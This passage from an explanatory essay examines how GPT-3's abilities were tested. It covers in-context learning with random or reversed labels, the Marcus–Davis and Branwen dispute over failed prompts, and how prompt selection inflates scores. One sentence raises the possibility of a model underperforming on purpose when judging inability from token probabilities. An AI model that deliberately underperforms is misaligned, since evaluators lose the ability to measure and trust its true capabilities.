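The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, that documents come from a simple random process called a hidden Markov model, and that the concept behind the prompt appeared in training. It therefore shows that identifying a known task would be enough to produce few-shot performance, but it does not rule out that GPT-3 sometimes learned a new task from a prompt.

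Xie and colleagues tested what happens without that last assumption. They trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but extra examples did not help when the prompts came from five new concepts. As with GPT-3, the small models' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. But GPT-3's training data contain far more than five patterns, and GPT-3 may be able to combine them in ways the small models could not.

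The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later extensions of the Bayesian account, but some evidence contradicts the account's strict form. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study which found that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires a Bayesian learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. A learner that expects to become more confident that the next label is "positive" should already be more confident. The biases towards recent and frequent labels described earlier also fit poorly with ideal Bayesian reasoning. The account is better read as an approximation of what examples do than as a description of the calculation inside the model.

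### Examples with random labels

If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong answers in them should do serious harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with labels chosen at random. A prompt could then look like this:

```
Review: A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: negative
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
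Review: The best cast of the year. Sentiment:
```

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (2022) tested six language models, including the full-size GPT-3, with two scoring methods each. It used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did much better than prompts with no examples.

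The researchers then changed other parts of the examples to see what did matter. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere generally lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method, in which the model predicts a label from a text. When the researchers listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like, which labels were available and how the two were laid out.

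Min and colleagues connected this with task location. If a model sorts reviews correctly after seeing random labels, it must have learned in training that "positive" goes with praise. But unlike Reynolds and McDonell, they considered examples the clearest and easiest way to specify a task, even if the model doesn't strictly need them.

They suspected that instructions work the same way, by bringing out an ability the model already has. As partial support, they cited a 2022 paper by Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, which found that irrelevant or misleading instructions did not lower performance much. That result also complicates the idea of task location, because if a misleading instruction works nearly as well as a good one, the model must be identifying the task from something other than the instruction's meaning.

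The average loss was small, but some losses were large. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. When every label in its classification examples was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points. Some of the models were also barely better than chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. Because GPT-3 was expensive to run, the researchers tested it on only six datasets.

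### Reversed and meaningless labels

Random labels contain no consistent rule for a model to learn. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), a study led by Google researchers, used examples that followed a consistent rule contradicting the labels' normal meanings. In these prompts, every positive review had the label "negative" and every negative review "positive". The researchers still graded answers by the normal meanings, so a model that followed the new rule would score below 50% on a task with two labels.

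Text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% when the labels in the examples were correct and 22.5% when they were all reversed. Reversing all of its original answers would have given a score of 9.7%, so the model reversed most of them. The base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly kept to the labels' normal meanings, whatever the examples showed.

The original GPT-3 models, including the full-size one, fell only to about 50%. Reversed examples stopped them from reliably using the labels' normal meanings but did not get them to adopt the opposite ones. This also qualifies the finding about random labels, because consistently wrong examples clearly affected GPT-3.

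Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet it did better than PaLM when the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the models better at learning new labels, but more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

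In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Princeton separated two effects of examples, which they called task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises tasks uses the example texts and the set of labels, but not the information about which label belongs to which text. In symbols, with xᵢ for the texts and yᵢ for their labels:

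p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

If this equation holds, shuffling the labels among the examples makes no difference. The researchers measured recognition with random labels, as Min and colleagues had done. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced each original label with a number, letter or symbol, assigned at random for each prompt. The model could then learn what "0" and "1" stood for only from the examples.

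Averaged over 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. When arbitrary labels such as numbers replaced the real ones, accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the full-size GPT-3 did as well with numbers as with the real labels. Accuracy with arbitrary labels improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

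The full-size GPT-3 could therefore learn an arbitrary label but did not follow a reversed one. These results are compatible because the examples with reversed labels had to overcome an existing association. GPT-3's training data often used "negative" for bad reviews, but nothing in it strongly linked "0" with them.

Neither experiment shows a model learning from the prompt how to tell praise from complaint. A model that follows reversed labels still has to sort the reviews correctly before it can swap the answers, and it learned to sort them in training. In a task with two labels, the examples only have to show which label goes with which group. Pan and colleagues acknowledged this problem and wrote that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

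In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), researchers gave a model sums with an unknown operator, such as "20(?)30 = 51", where the answer is the ordinary total plus one. Without examples, the model replied that the operator's meaning was unclear. As the researchers added examples, its answers first followed ordinary addition and later the new rule. The demonstration used only a few prompts, but it suggests that a model may first follow the nearest familiar task and need more examples to switch to the new one.

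Another experiment in the Google-led study is a harder test for the idea that examples only identify a task. It gave models lists of numbers labelled "foo" or "bar" according to whether a weighted sum of the numbers passed a threshold. Large enough models labelled new lists more accurately than chance. They may have learned in training how to look for such patterns, but the particular rule had to come from the examples.

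### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for recognition and learning in the models' internal calculations. In 2023 and 2024, two groups ran models on prompts with examples and recorded part of the internal state, a list of numbers later called a task vector. They then inserted it while the model processed a prompt without examples. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) report in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that models given such vectors can perform almost as well as they do with examples.

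Task vectors fit well with the view that examples identify a task the model already knows. A single vector, which is a list of numbers, can replace a whole set of examples. This suggests that the examples supply something compact, such as which task to do, rather than something as large as the vocabulary of French. But a vector could also hold a simple new rule, such as "swap the labels", so the method alone doesn't rule out that the model learns from the examples.

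Yang and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They tested models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, using eight examples per prompt. They gave each head a recognition score, which measures how strongly it pushes the model's internal state towards the available labels as a group, and a learning score, which measures how strongly it favours the correct label over the others.

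Different heads tended to score highest on the two measures. Heads with high recognition scores were often also induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In a few-shot prompt, an induction head at the last "Sentiment:" would attend to the words that followed each earlier "Sentiment:". On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. They seem to help the model identify the possible answers more than they help it choose the right one.

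Yang and colleagues also found that models do badly without examples partly because their internal state is poorly aligned with the available labels. Task vectors built from recognition heads correct this misalignment, which would explain why the vectors work.

These results don't settle the argument about GPT-3, because Yang and colleagues define recognition as identifying the set of labels, which is narrower than what Reynolds and McDonell meant by task location. A head that favours "positive" after a glowing review gets a high learning score, even if the model learned in training that glowing reviews are positive. The finding that different heads handle recognition and learning is useful, but it does not show how much of what Yang and colleagues call learning depends on the examples.

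The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot performance. Their combination of two small models outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters.

### What came from training and what came from the prompt

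Most tasks need several kinds of knowledge, and the prompt can supply some of them while training supplies the rest. The table applies this to the tasks above and to one more from Brown and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for a sentence using each. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

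| Task | From training | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Translating French | Both languages | Direction and layout |
| WebQuestions | The facts | Form of the answer |
| Sorting reviews, usual labels | Telling praise from complaint | The labels and layout |
| Sorting reviews, reversed or arbitrary labels | Telling praise from complaint | Which label means which |
| Sums with an unknown operator | Addition | The extra one |
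| Using an invented word | Grammar, and how definitions work | The word's meaning |
| Labelling lists of numbers | Perhaps a general way to find patterns | The rule |

Task location describes the first three rows well. In the other rows, the prompt supplied information the model could not have had, but the model still needed skills from training to use it.

Unscrambling words is the hardest case to classify. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 learned to do this from the prompt, because it rarely succeeded without examples and such artificial puzzles were unlikely to appear in its training data, although they could not be certain that the puzzles were absent. GPT-3 removed inserted characters from 8% of words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. With the same numbers of examples, it restored 4%, 22% and 38% of words whose letters had been shifted round.

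The first part of that argument is weak. An unclear prompt without examples also produces a low score, as the translation results showed, and the scores here rise much as they did in the invented Bayesian example. The second part is stronger, but web pages do contain anagrams and words with odd characters. Trying a range of clearer zero-shot prompts would have been a better test. If one had scored close to 67%, it would have shown that GPT-3 could already do the task. If all had failed, that would have been evidence that GPT-3 learned the task from the examples, but not proof, because a better prompt might still exist.

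## What did a failed prompt show about ability?

A failed prompt showed that GPT-3 did not do a task with one wording and one choice of settings, which was weak evidence about what it could do with others. In 2020, users interested in the best result GPT-3 could give often answered a published failure with a prompt that worked. Critics were interested in the result a person could expect, and replied that such prompts proved little because nobody could tell in advance which ones would work.

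### Why a failure counts for less than a success

Gwern Branwen summed up the users' side in 2020 as "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". The argument has three premises:

1. GPT-3's output depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as on what the model learned in training.
2. A tester tries only a tiny share of the possible prompts and settings.
3. A model without the relevant knowledge will rarely answer correctly, but a model with it can easily answer wrongly.

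If these are true, a right answer is good evidence of knowledge, while a wrong answer may only reflect a bad prompt. Branwen compared this to testing a child's intelligence. A child can hardly get a high score by accident, but one who dislikes the examiner or misunderstands the instructions can easily get a low one. Similarly, in surveys, a few per cent of respondents will agree that lizard people rule the earth, some out of boredom or as a joke, so a single odd answer is a poor guide to what someone believes.

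The weak point in this argument is the claim that a model without the knowledge will rarely answer correctly. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and a prompt can reveal the answer.

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let S(p) be the share of questions a model answers correctly with prompt p, counting the settings as part of the prompt. Let A be all the prompts the tester would allow, and T the prompts the tester tries. Then:

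max S(p) for p in T ≤ max S(p) for p in A

This holds because every prompt in T is also in A. If three prompts score 20%, 35% and 50%, the model's best score is at least 50%, and a fourth prompt that scores lower, say 10%, does not reduce that bound.

The inequality is about true success rates. Measured scores are partly luck, so the highest of many tends to overstate the best true rate. The tester also has to say which prompts are allowed in A. If A includes prompts that state the answer, any model that can copy text has a best score of 100%.

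### Marcus and Davis's tests

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis printed six prompts on which GPT-3 had failed. They concluded that nobody could trust what it wrote about the world.

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they first tried their prompts in AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on a version of the model. They dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly and kept no record of those. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran the rest on GPT-3 itself. Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) gives the full list of 157 tests, which they graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

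The failures in the essay therefore came from GPT-3, not the game. Branwen later wrote that GPT-3 had solved half of the problems that AI Dungeon got wrong. This shows that AI Dungeon was a poor substitute for GPT-3. Its developers had trained their model further on adventure stories, and players could not control the settings or the whole prompt. But Branwen's figure matches the 71 successes that Marcus and Davis had published themselves, so it does not show that anyone reran their published failures and got correct answers.

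The overall success rate is almost useless for judging GPT-3, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged, because they wrote the prompts to be hard and then removed those that a related model could handle. If the two models had behaved identically, GPT-3 would have failed every test.

Some of the grading was also open to dispute. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Critics objected that the prompt was just as unrealistic, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses.

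The list is more useful as evidence of how much the settings mattered. Summers-Stay ran 75 of the prompts twice, once at a temperature of 0 and once at 0.7 with settings that excluded unlikely tokens and discouraged repetition.

| Result by Marcus and Davis's grading | Prompts out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Success at temperature 0 | 45 |
| Success at temperature 0.7 | 23 |
| Success at both | 18 |
| Success at one or both | 50 |

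A tester would have reported a success rate of 60% using only temperature 0, but 31% using only temperature 0.7. Part of the gap comes from the grading. At temperature 0, GPT-3 often repeated the prompt, which Marcus and Davis did not penalize. At 0.7, it more often went off topic, which they usually did penalize. For example, they failed a continuation about a camping trip that correctly identified the leaking tent as the children's remaining problem but then added that "the children are like people".

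A temperature of 0 is not always the fairer choice. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that it can produce the same wrong answer every time, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a token that has a probability of 0.6, and the most likely next token has a probability of 0.3, so the pair has a probability of 0.18. The right answer starts with a token at 0.4 and continues with one at 0.9, so its probability is 0.36. At temperature 0, the software picks the wrong first token and misses the more probable answer.

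A space at the end of a prompt could also change the result. One prompt described sixty potential jurors, 38 of whom were released, and ended with "resulting in a jury of". Marcus and Davis had accidentally left a space after "of", and GPT-3 continued with a stray page number and the word "twelve". Without the space, it correctly continued with 22. GPT-3's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends in a space splits the text in an unusual way. Marcus and Davis called the model "ridiculously sensitive" to such spaces, and their own tests support the premise that output depends heavily on the prompt.

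### The argument from reliability

Marcus and Davis knew that better prompts could fix many of the failures. In one of their examples, the original prompt says that you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, you are very thirsty, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The reworded prompt introduced a series of questions about mixtures, some dangerous and others fine, then repeated the story and included two possible answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture."

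They argued that this was no help to a user, who has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will give the right answer. The objection is serious, because someone who keeps rewording a question until GPT-3 answers correctly must already know the answer. Someone who doesn't know it sees two confident replies, one with a fatal outcome and one with a harmless outcome, and has no reason to prefer either.

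Both sides could be right about the same model. Suppose there are ten natural ways to word a question. One wording gets the right answer 95% of the time, and each of the other nine gets it 40% of the time. A user who picks a wording at random can expect a right answer 45.5% of the time. Branwen's argument is about the best score, and Marcus and Davis's is about the average. The average matters to a company that wants to sell GPT-3's answers, while the best score matters to anyone who wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model.

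The failures do not establish Marcus and Davis's stronger conclusion, that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". They said GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died because such phrases often follow sentences like the ones in the prompt. Branwen's side could accept that explanation, because a writer who mentions a bad cold and a drink the character can't smell is usually telling a story about poison. In another run, GPT-3 even added a moral about knowing what you drink. A model that had learned that grape juice is harmless might still continue the story with a death.

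The reworded prompt doesn't settle the matter either, since a guess would have been right half the time. A better test would have fixed the same frame in advance and applied it to perhaps sixty mixtures, half of them dangerous. A high score would have been evidence that GPT-3 could tell dangerous mixtures from safe ones. It would also have partly answered the reliability objection, because a user could then apply the frame to a new mixture without knowing the answer. But a wording that does well on average can still fail on a particular question.

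Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It gave four correct answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran the whole set on text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model described earlier, and counted 40 successes in 80 tests. The newer model failed some problems that the 2020 model had solved. For example, the 2020 model correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but the 2022 model answered five.

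Their objection to Alexander's method is sound, but their own comparison understates the improvement. They compared a 50% success rate in 2022 with 45% in 2020 and called the gain slight. The 2020 figure combines results from two temperatures, while the 2022 tests used only 0.7. At 0.7, the earlier model had succeeded on 31% of the prompts. The other settings and a few prompts also differed, so the comparison is still rough.

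### Nonsense questions

The argument over nonsense questions was similar. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has and how many bonks are in a quoit. It answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. It also said that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

Lacker used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions, each with a direct answer. In a text like that, the next question also gets a direct answer. He noted that the prompt had no examples of nonsense and that other prompts could change the model's behaviour drastically.

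Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of such replies. GPT-3 began to reject nonsense. Cammarata explained that the model was continuing the text as the AI in it would, not trying to be right. Summers-Stay had similarly compared GPT-3, in remarks to Marcus and Davis, to an improvising actor who never breaks character and makes up whatever he doesn't know.

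Cammarata said he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of the prompt at a temperature of 0 in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020).

| Questions | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible but physically impossible | 6 of 6 |
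| Sensible but unknowable | 5 of 10 |

The table measures only whether GPT-3 recognised a question as sensible. GPT-3 often answered questions about impossible things wrongly, for example by agreeing that a person can walk to Mars.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-3 did not treat all questions alike, but weaker evidence that it could recognise nonsense in general. The score of 10 out of 10 includes a question about how a hard drive works, which GPT-3 at first rejected. Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, and after he added two sensible ones, the model answered correctly. He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "How do you spackle a wall?" These eight questions are not in the table.

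The hard drive question shows that a prompt can fail even when GPT-3 is able to answer. The most probable reply was "Yo be real", but when Sabeti typed the first word of an ordinary answer himself, GPT-3 completed it with a statement that a hard drive stores data with a magnetic field.

Davis (2022) suspected that prompts of this kind separated ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He tested a version that also let GPT-3 reply "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer. It replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd question that has an answer. It replied that it did not know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. It attempted seven answers and got five right. Davis judged that the model did better than chance at telling the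 three kinds of question apart but was "certainly not reliable". The sample was small, but his explanation also fits the sensible questions that Sabeti's prompt rejected.

### Can any failure count against an ability?

If users could blame every failure on the prompt, no test could disprove the claim that GPT-3 has a hidden ability, which would be a good reason to distrust the claim. Branwen's rule was to eliminate bad prompts, unsuitable settings, tokenisation and a short context window as causes before concluding that a model can't do something. The rule is only useful with a limit on how long to keep looking for such causes.

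Token probabilities provide one kind of evidence that a model lacks an ability. In Branwen's parity test, described earlier, the probabilities of the two answers stayed near 50:50 however many examples he added. When GPT-3 labelled too many film reviews positive, a different threshold recovered the right answers, but there was no such signal to recover in the parity probabilities. Such near-even probabilities are much stronger evidence of inability than a list of wrong answers, provided the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

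Even so, the failure is evidence against only one way of doing the task, because Branwen's examples asked for the answer immediately. Kojima and colleagues' coin problems also test parity, since an even number of flips leaves the coin heads up. A later model, text-davinci-002, did much better on them when it wrote out its working. Because that was a different model on a short version of the task, the result doesn't show that the original GPT-3 could have done the same. It does mean that saying "GPT-3 can't do parity" went beyond what Branwen's test had shown.

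Testers can also score failed attempts separately from cases where the model never attempted the task, as Reynolds and McDonell proposed for translation. Marcus and Davis's list contains both kinds of failure. When a prompt said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." After a long problem about dolls, it wrote that it was too lazy to draw a picture. Neither continuation attempts an answer, so they show very little about whether GPT-3 could have given one.

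In other failures, GPT-3 did attempt the task. It wrote that a shelf of 15 trophies still held 15 after someone sold five and added one. It also failed all four prompts about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse, at both temperatures. Those eight wrong continuations are better evidence of a gap in ability than one evasive reply, though all four prompts used the same story form and could share the same fault. Testers should define what counts as an attempt before the test, because otherwise someone defending the model could relabel any wrong answer as a non-attempt.

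Stating how hard someone searched makes a claim of inability more precise. Suppose a share q of all prompts of a certain kind would work. The chance that n prompts chosen at random from that kind all fail is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the prompts worked, 30 tries would all fail only about 4% of the time. Thirty failures are therefore good evidence that fewer than a tenth of such prompts work. They do not rule out success with a rare prompt or a different kind of prompt. For example, a tester who writes 30 sums without commas learns little about sums with commas. But a tester can use failures to estimate q, the share of prompts that work, which is close to what Marcus and Davis cared about.

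Results on the Word-in-Context test show that a serious search for prompts can miss ones that work. In each question, the model gets two sentences containing the same word and must say whether the word has the same meaning in both. For "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river" and "He robbed a bank", the answer would be "no". Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about chance, and wrote that they had tried several phrasings without finding one that did well. Branwen reported that better prompts raised the score above 70%.

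If that figure is right, GPT-3's developers had mistaken a prompting problem for a weakness in the model. The figure is stronger evidence if it comes from more questions. A guesser would get 70 or more out of 100 about once in 25,000 tries, but 14 or more out of 20 about once in 17. A user who tried a few dozen prompts on 20 questions could expect to score 14 or more at least once by luck.

### What it means to have a capability

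The disagreement was partly about what it means to say that a model "can" do something. GPT-3's handling of nonsense questions is a hard case for each of several accounts of capability, because it did well with a good prompt but failed on questions close to the examples it was given.

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is what the speaker says, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. On this view, a misleading prompt affects GPT-3 as tiredness affects a speaker, and Lacker's results were poor performance that hid some competence. But the distinction gives no way to tell interference from a lack of competence. When GPT-3 rejected the question about spackling a wall, it may have been competent but misled by a similar example, or it may only ever have matched questions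 to examples, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

Chen and colleagues' definition, from the Codex paper, is easier to apply. By that definition, GPT-3 could reject nonsense, because Cammarata's prompt got it to do so. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so GPT-3 would also count as capable if a prompt worked 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned only if it can also detect when the user wants the better output. Lacker's prompt gave no sign that he wanted rejections, so his results are better described as the product of an unclear prompt than as misalignment.

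In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried, and they work out what "trying" could mean for a program. On this account, a prompt that never sets the task doesn't test the capability, so GPT-3's answer to Lacker that the sun has one eye doesn't show that it couldn't recognize nonsense. Frequent failure on a prompt that sets the task clearly does count against the capability. GPT-3 would then have a narrow capability to tell common factual questions from strings of random words, but not a general capability to tell sense from nonsense.

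*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, focuses more on two mistakes in evaluation. Evaluators may overlook a side demand of a test that prevents a competent model from doing well, or they may dismiss a model's method because people would use a different one. Lacker's prompt is a good example of the first mistake. The second bears on Davis's suspicion that GPT-3 was only detecting unusual questions. Using that method wouldn't count against GPT-3 if the method gave the right answers, but it led the model to reject the question about muses and planets.

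Harding and Sharadin's account handles this case best because it counts both the successes that a clear prompt makes possible and the failures that remain. Someone still has to decide what success rate is high enough. Fourteen out of fifteen may be enough for a party game, but a pharmacy would want a far higher rate before letting a model answer questions about mixing drugs.

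## What did a successful prompt show about ability?

A successful prompt showed that GPT-3 could produce a good answer, but not that it could do so without human help. A person may have picked the best of many outputs, used labelled answers to pick the best of many prompts, or written part of the solution into the prompt. Branwen's argument relies on the assumption that a model without an ability will rarely seem to have it. That assumption becomes less safe as the person makes more attempts and as the prompt can hold more information about the answers.

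### Picking the best output

Branwen estimated how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. With the largest GPT-2 model, which he had trained further on poetry, he kept one poem in 50 to 100. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, he kept about one in five, and perhaps one in three.

A reader who sees only the published poem can't tell these rates apart. Someone who reads 100 poems has a 63% chance of finding at least one good one if the rate is one in 100, and will find about 20 if it is one in five. Branwen's rates are rough and reflect one person's taste, but they are better evidence about the two models than any single poem.

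Someone who chooses among a model's poems contributes taste while the model still writes every line, but someone who chooses among its answers to a question with a right answer can contribute the answer itself. If a model guesses at random among four options, a person who knows the right one and asks up to ten times has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once, and a screenshot of that attempt would make the model seem to know the answer. Taking the most common of 40 answers, as Kojima and colleagues did with PaLM, avoids this problem because nobody has to know the right answer to make the selection.

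### Picking the best prompt

As with the Word-in-Context scores, a tester who tries several prompts on the same questions and reports the best score also benefits from luck. If one prompt has a probability p of reaching some score by guessing, the chance that at least one of 16 independent prompts reaches it is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

The table applies this to yes-or-no questions on which the model only guesses.

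| Questions | Correct answers | Chance for one prompt, % | Chance for the best of 16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 or more | 5.8 | 61 |
| 50 | 35 or more | 0.33 | 5 |
| 100 | 70 or more | 0.004 | 0.06 |

With 20 questions, a tester would more often than not find a prompt that scores at least 70%, even if the model answers at random. The simplest remedy is to test the winning prompt on 20 new questions, where a model answering at random again has only a 5.8% chance of getting 14 or more right.

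The same model tends to make the same mistakes with many real prompts, so their results are not independent and luck usually adds less than this. Real prompts also differ in quality, so a tester can find one that is truly better by choosing among them, but needs labelled answers to do it.

### Choosing with five examples

Few-shot prompting was appealing because it needed only a handful of labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested whether five were also enough to choose a good prompt. They used LAMA, a set of facts covering 41 relations, such as where a person was born. They left out questions whose answers were easy to guess from a name in the question, such as which company created the Apple Watch.

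The test covered nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Each relation had up to 16 prompts, an average of 12. Some were hand-written, and others were paraphrases or phrases taken from Wikipedia. The researchers tested each prompt with the same five solved examples in all 120 possible orders, so that a lucky order would not decide the result.

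They tried two ways of choosing a prompt from the five examples alone. Cross-validation hides one example, puts the other four in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives the hidden answer. It repeats this for each example and picks the prompt with the best overall result. Minimum description length instead has the model predict each example from the ones before it.

On average, prompts chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They beat the average prompt but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best. For the full-size GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, while a random choice would find it 9% of the time.

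Choosing prompts by cross-validation was also unreliable. For most model sizes, it had only about a 56% chance of picking a better-than-average prompt. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently help, although the researchers tested this only on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. More computation did not help much either. Similar problems appeared on three classification tasks, including Word-in-Context, even with only three or four prompts to choose from.

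Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated few-shot ability. Researchers had said their methods needed a few examples, but had often chosen the wording of a prompt using many more held-out examples, which are labelled examples that don't appear in the prompt. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had used such examples to try different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations for GPT-3. Smaller models with prompts chosen using held-out examples often beat larger models with prompts chosen using five examples, so comparisons between models could also be misleading.

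Even "zero-shot" results could depend on labelled data. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, achieved high zero-shot accuracy on the image collection ImageNet. Perez and colleagues saw in CLIP's code that OpenAI had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images.

The conclusion is sound for a user with only five labelled examples, but the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 5 to 7 points. The researchers appear to have picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions, about 120 per relation, so that score was probably partly due to luck.

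A believer in latent capability can also reply that the best prompt worked without any change to the model's parameters. Choosing one of 16 prompts takes at most four bits of information from the labelled answers, because 2⁴ = 16. Four bits can't hold the birthplaces of hundreds of people, so the model must have learned most of them in training. Once someone has found a good prompt, other people can use it without labelled examples. The finding therefore limits what a user could expect when starting a new task, but it is much weaker evidence against the model's ability.

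Four bits could still be enough to favour a prompt that makes the model give the most common answer more often. This problem is more serious when a computer searches through far more than 16 prompts.

### Automatic search

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for better prompts for models that fill in blanks. They noted that a model might give the right profession for "Obama worked as a ____" but not for "Obama is a ____ by profession". They raised accuracy on the LAMA benchmark from 31.1% to 39.6% by mining text for phrases, paraphrasing prompts and combining the answers from several prompts. Like Branwen with GPT-3, they treated any prompt's score as a lower bound on what a model knows, and they presented their result as a tighter bound.

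Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, removed the requirement that a prompt make sense. Their method adds a few "trigger" tokens to every input and chooses them as follows:

1. Start with placeholders in the trigger positions.
2. For one position, use the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output, to estimate which tokens would most raise the probability of the correct labels.
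3. Try the most promising tokens on labelled examples and keep the best one.
4. Repeat this many times, then return the prompt that does best on a separate set of labelled examples.

For film reviews, the best prompt for RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model with 355 million parameters, looked like this:

```
a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ____
```

The review is "a real joy." and the rest is the trigger. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% when "this movie was ____" followed the review. The method also used labelled reviews to choose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative, so the trigger may not explain the whole gain. Shin and colleagues concluded that such models have an inherent ability to judge sentiment.

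The nonsense prompt seems to support them, since nothing in it explains how to recognise praise, but a meaningless string can still contain information about the labelled examples used to choose it. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to fill five positions from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so the choice can carry up to 74 bits, compared with four bits for a choice among 16 prompts.

A "soft" prompt has room for much more. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, skipped the tokens and adjusted the vectors directly, so they no longer had to match any word. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the vectors to minimise:

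L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | t(s))

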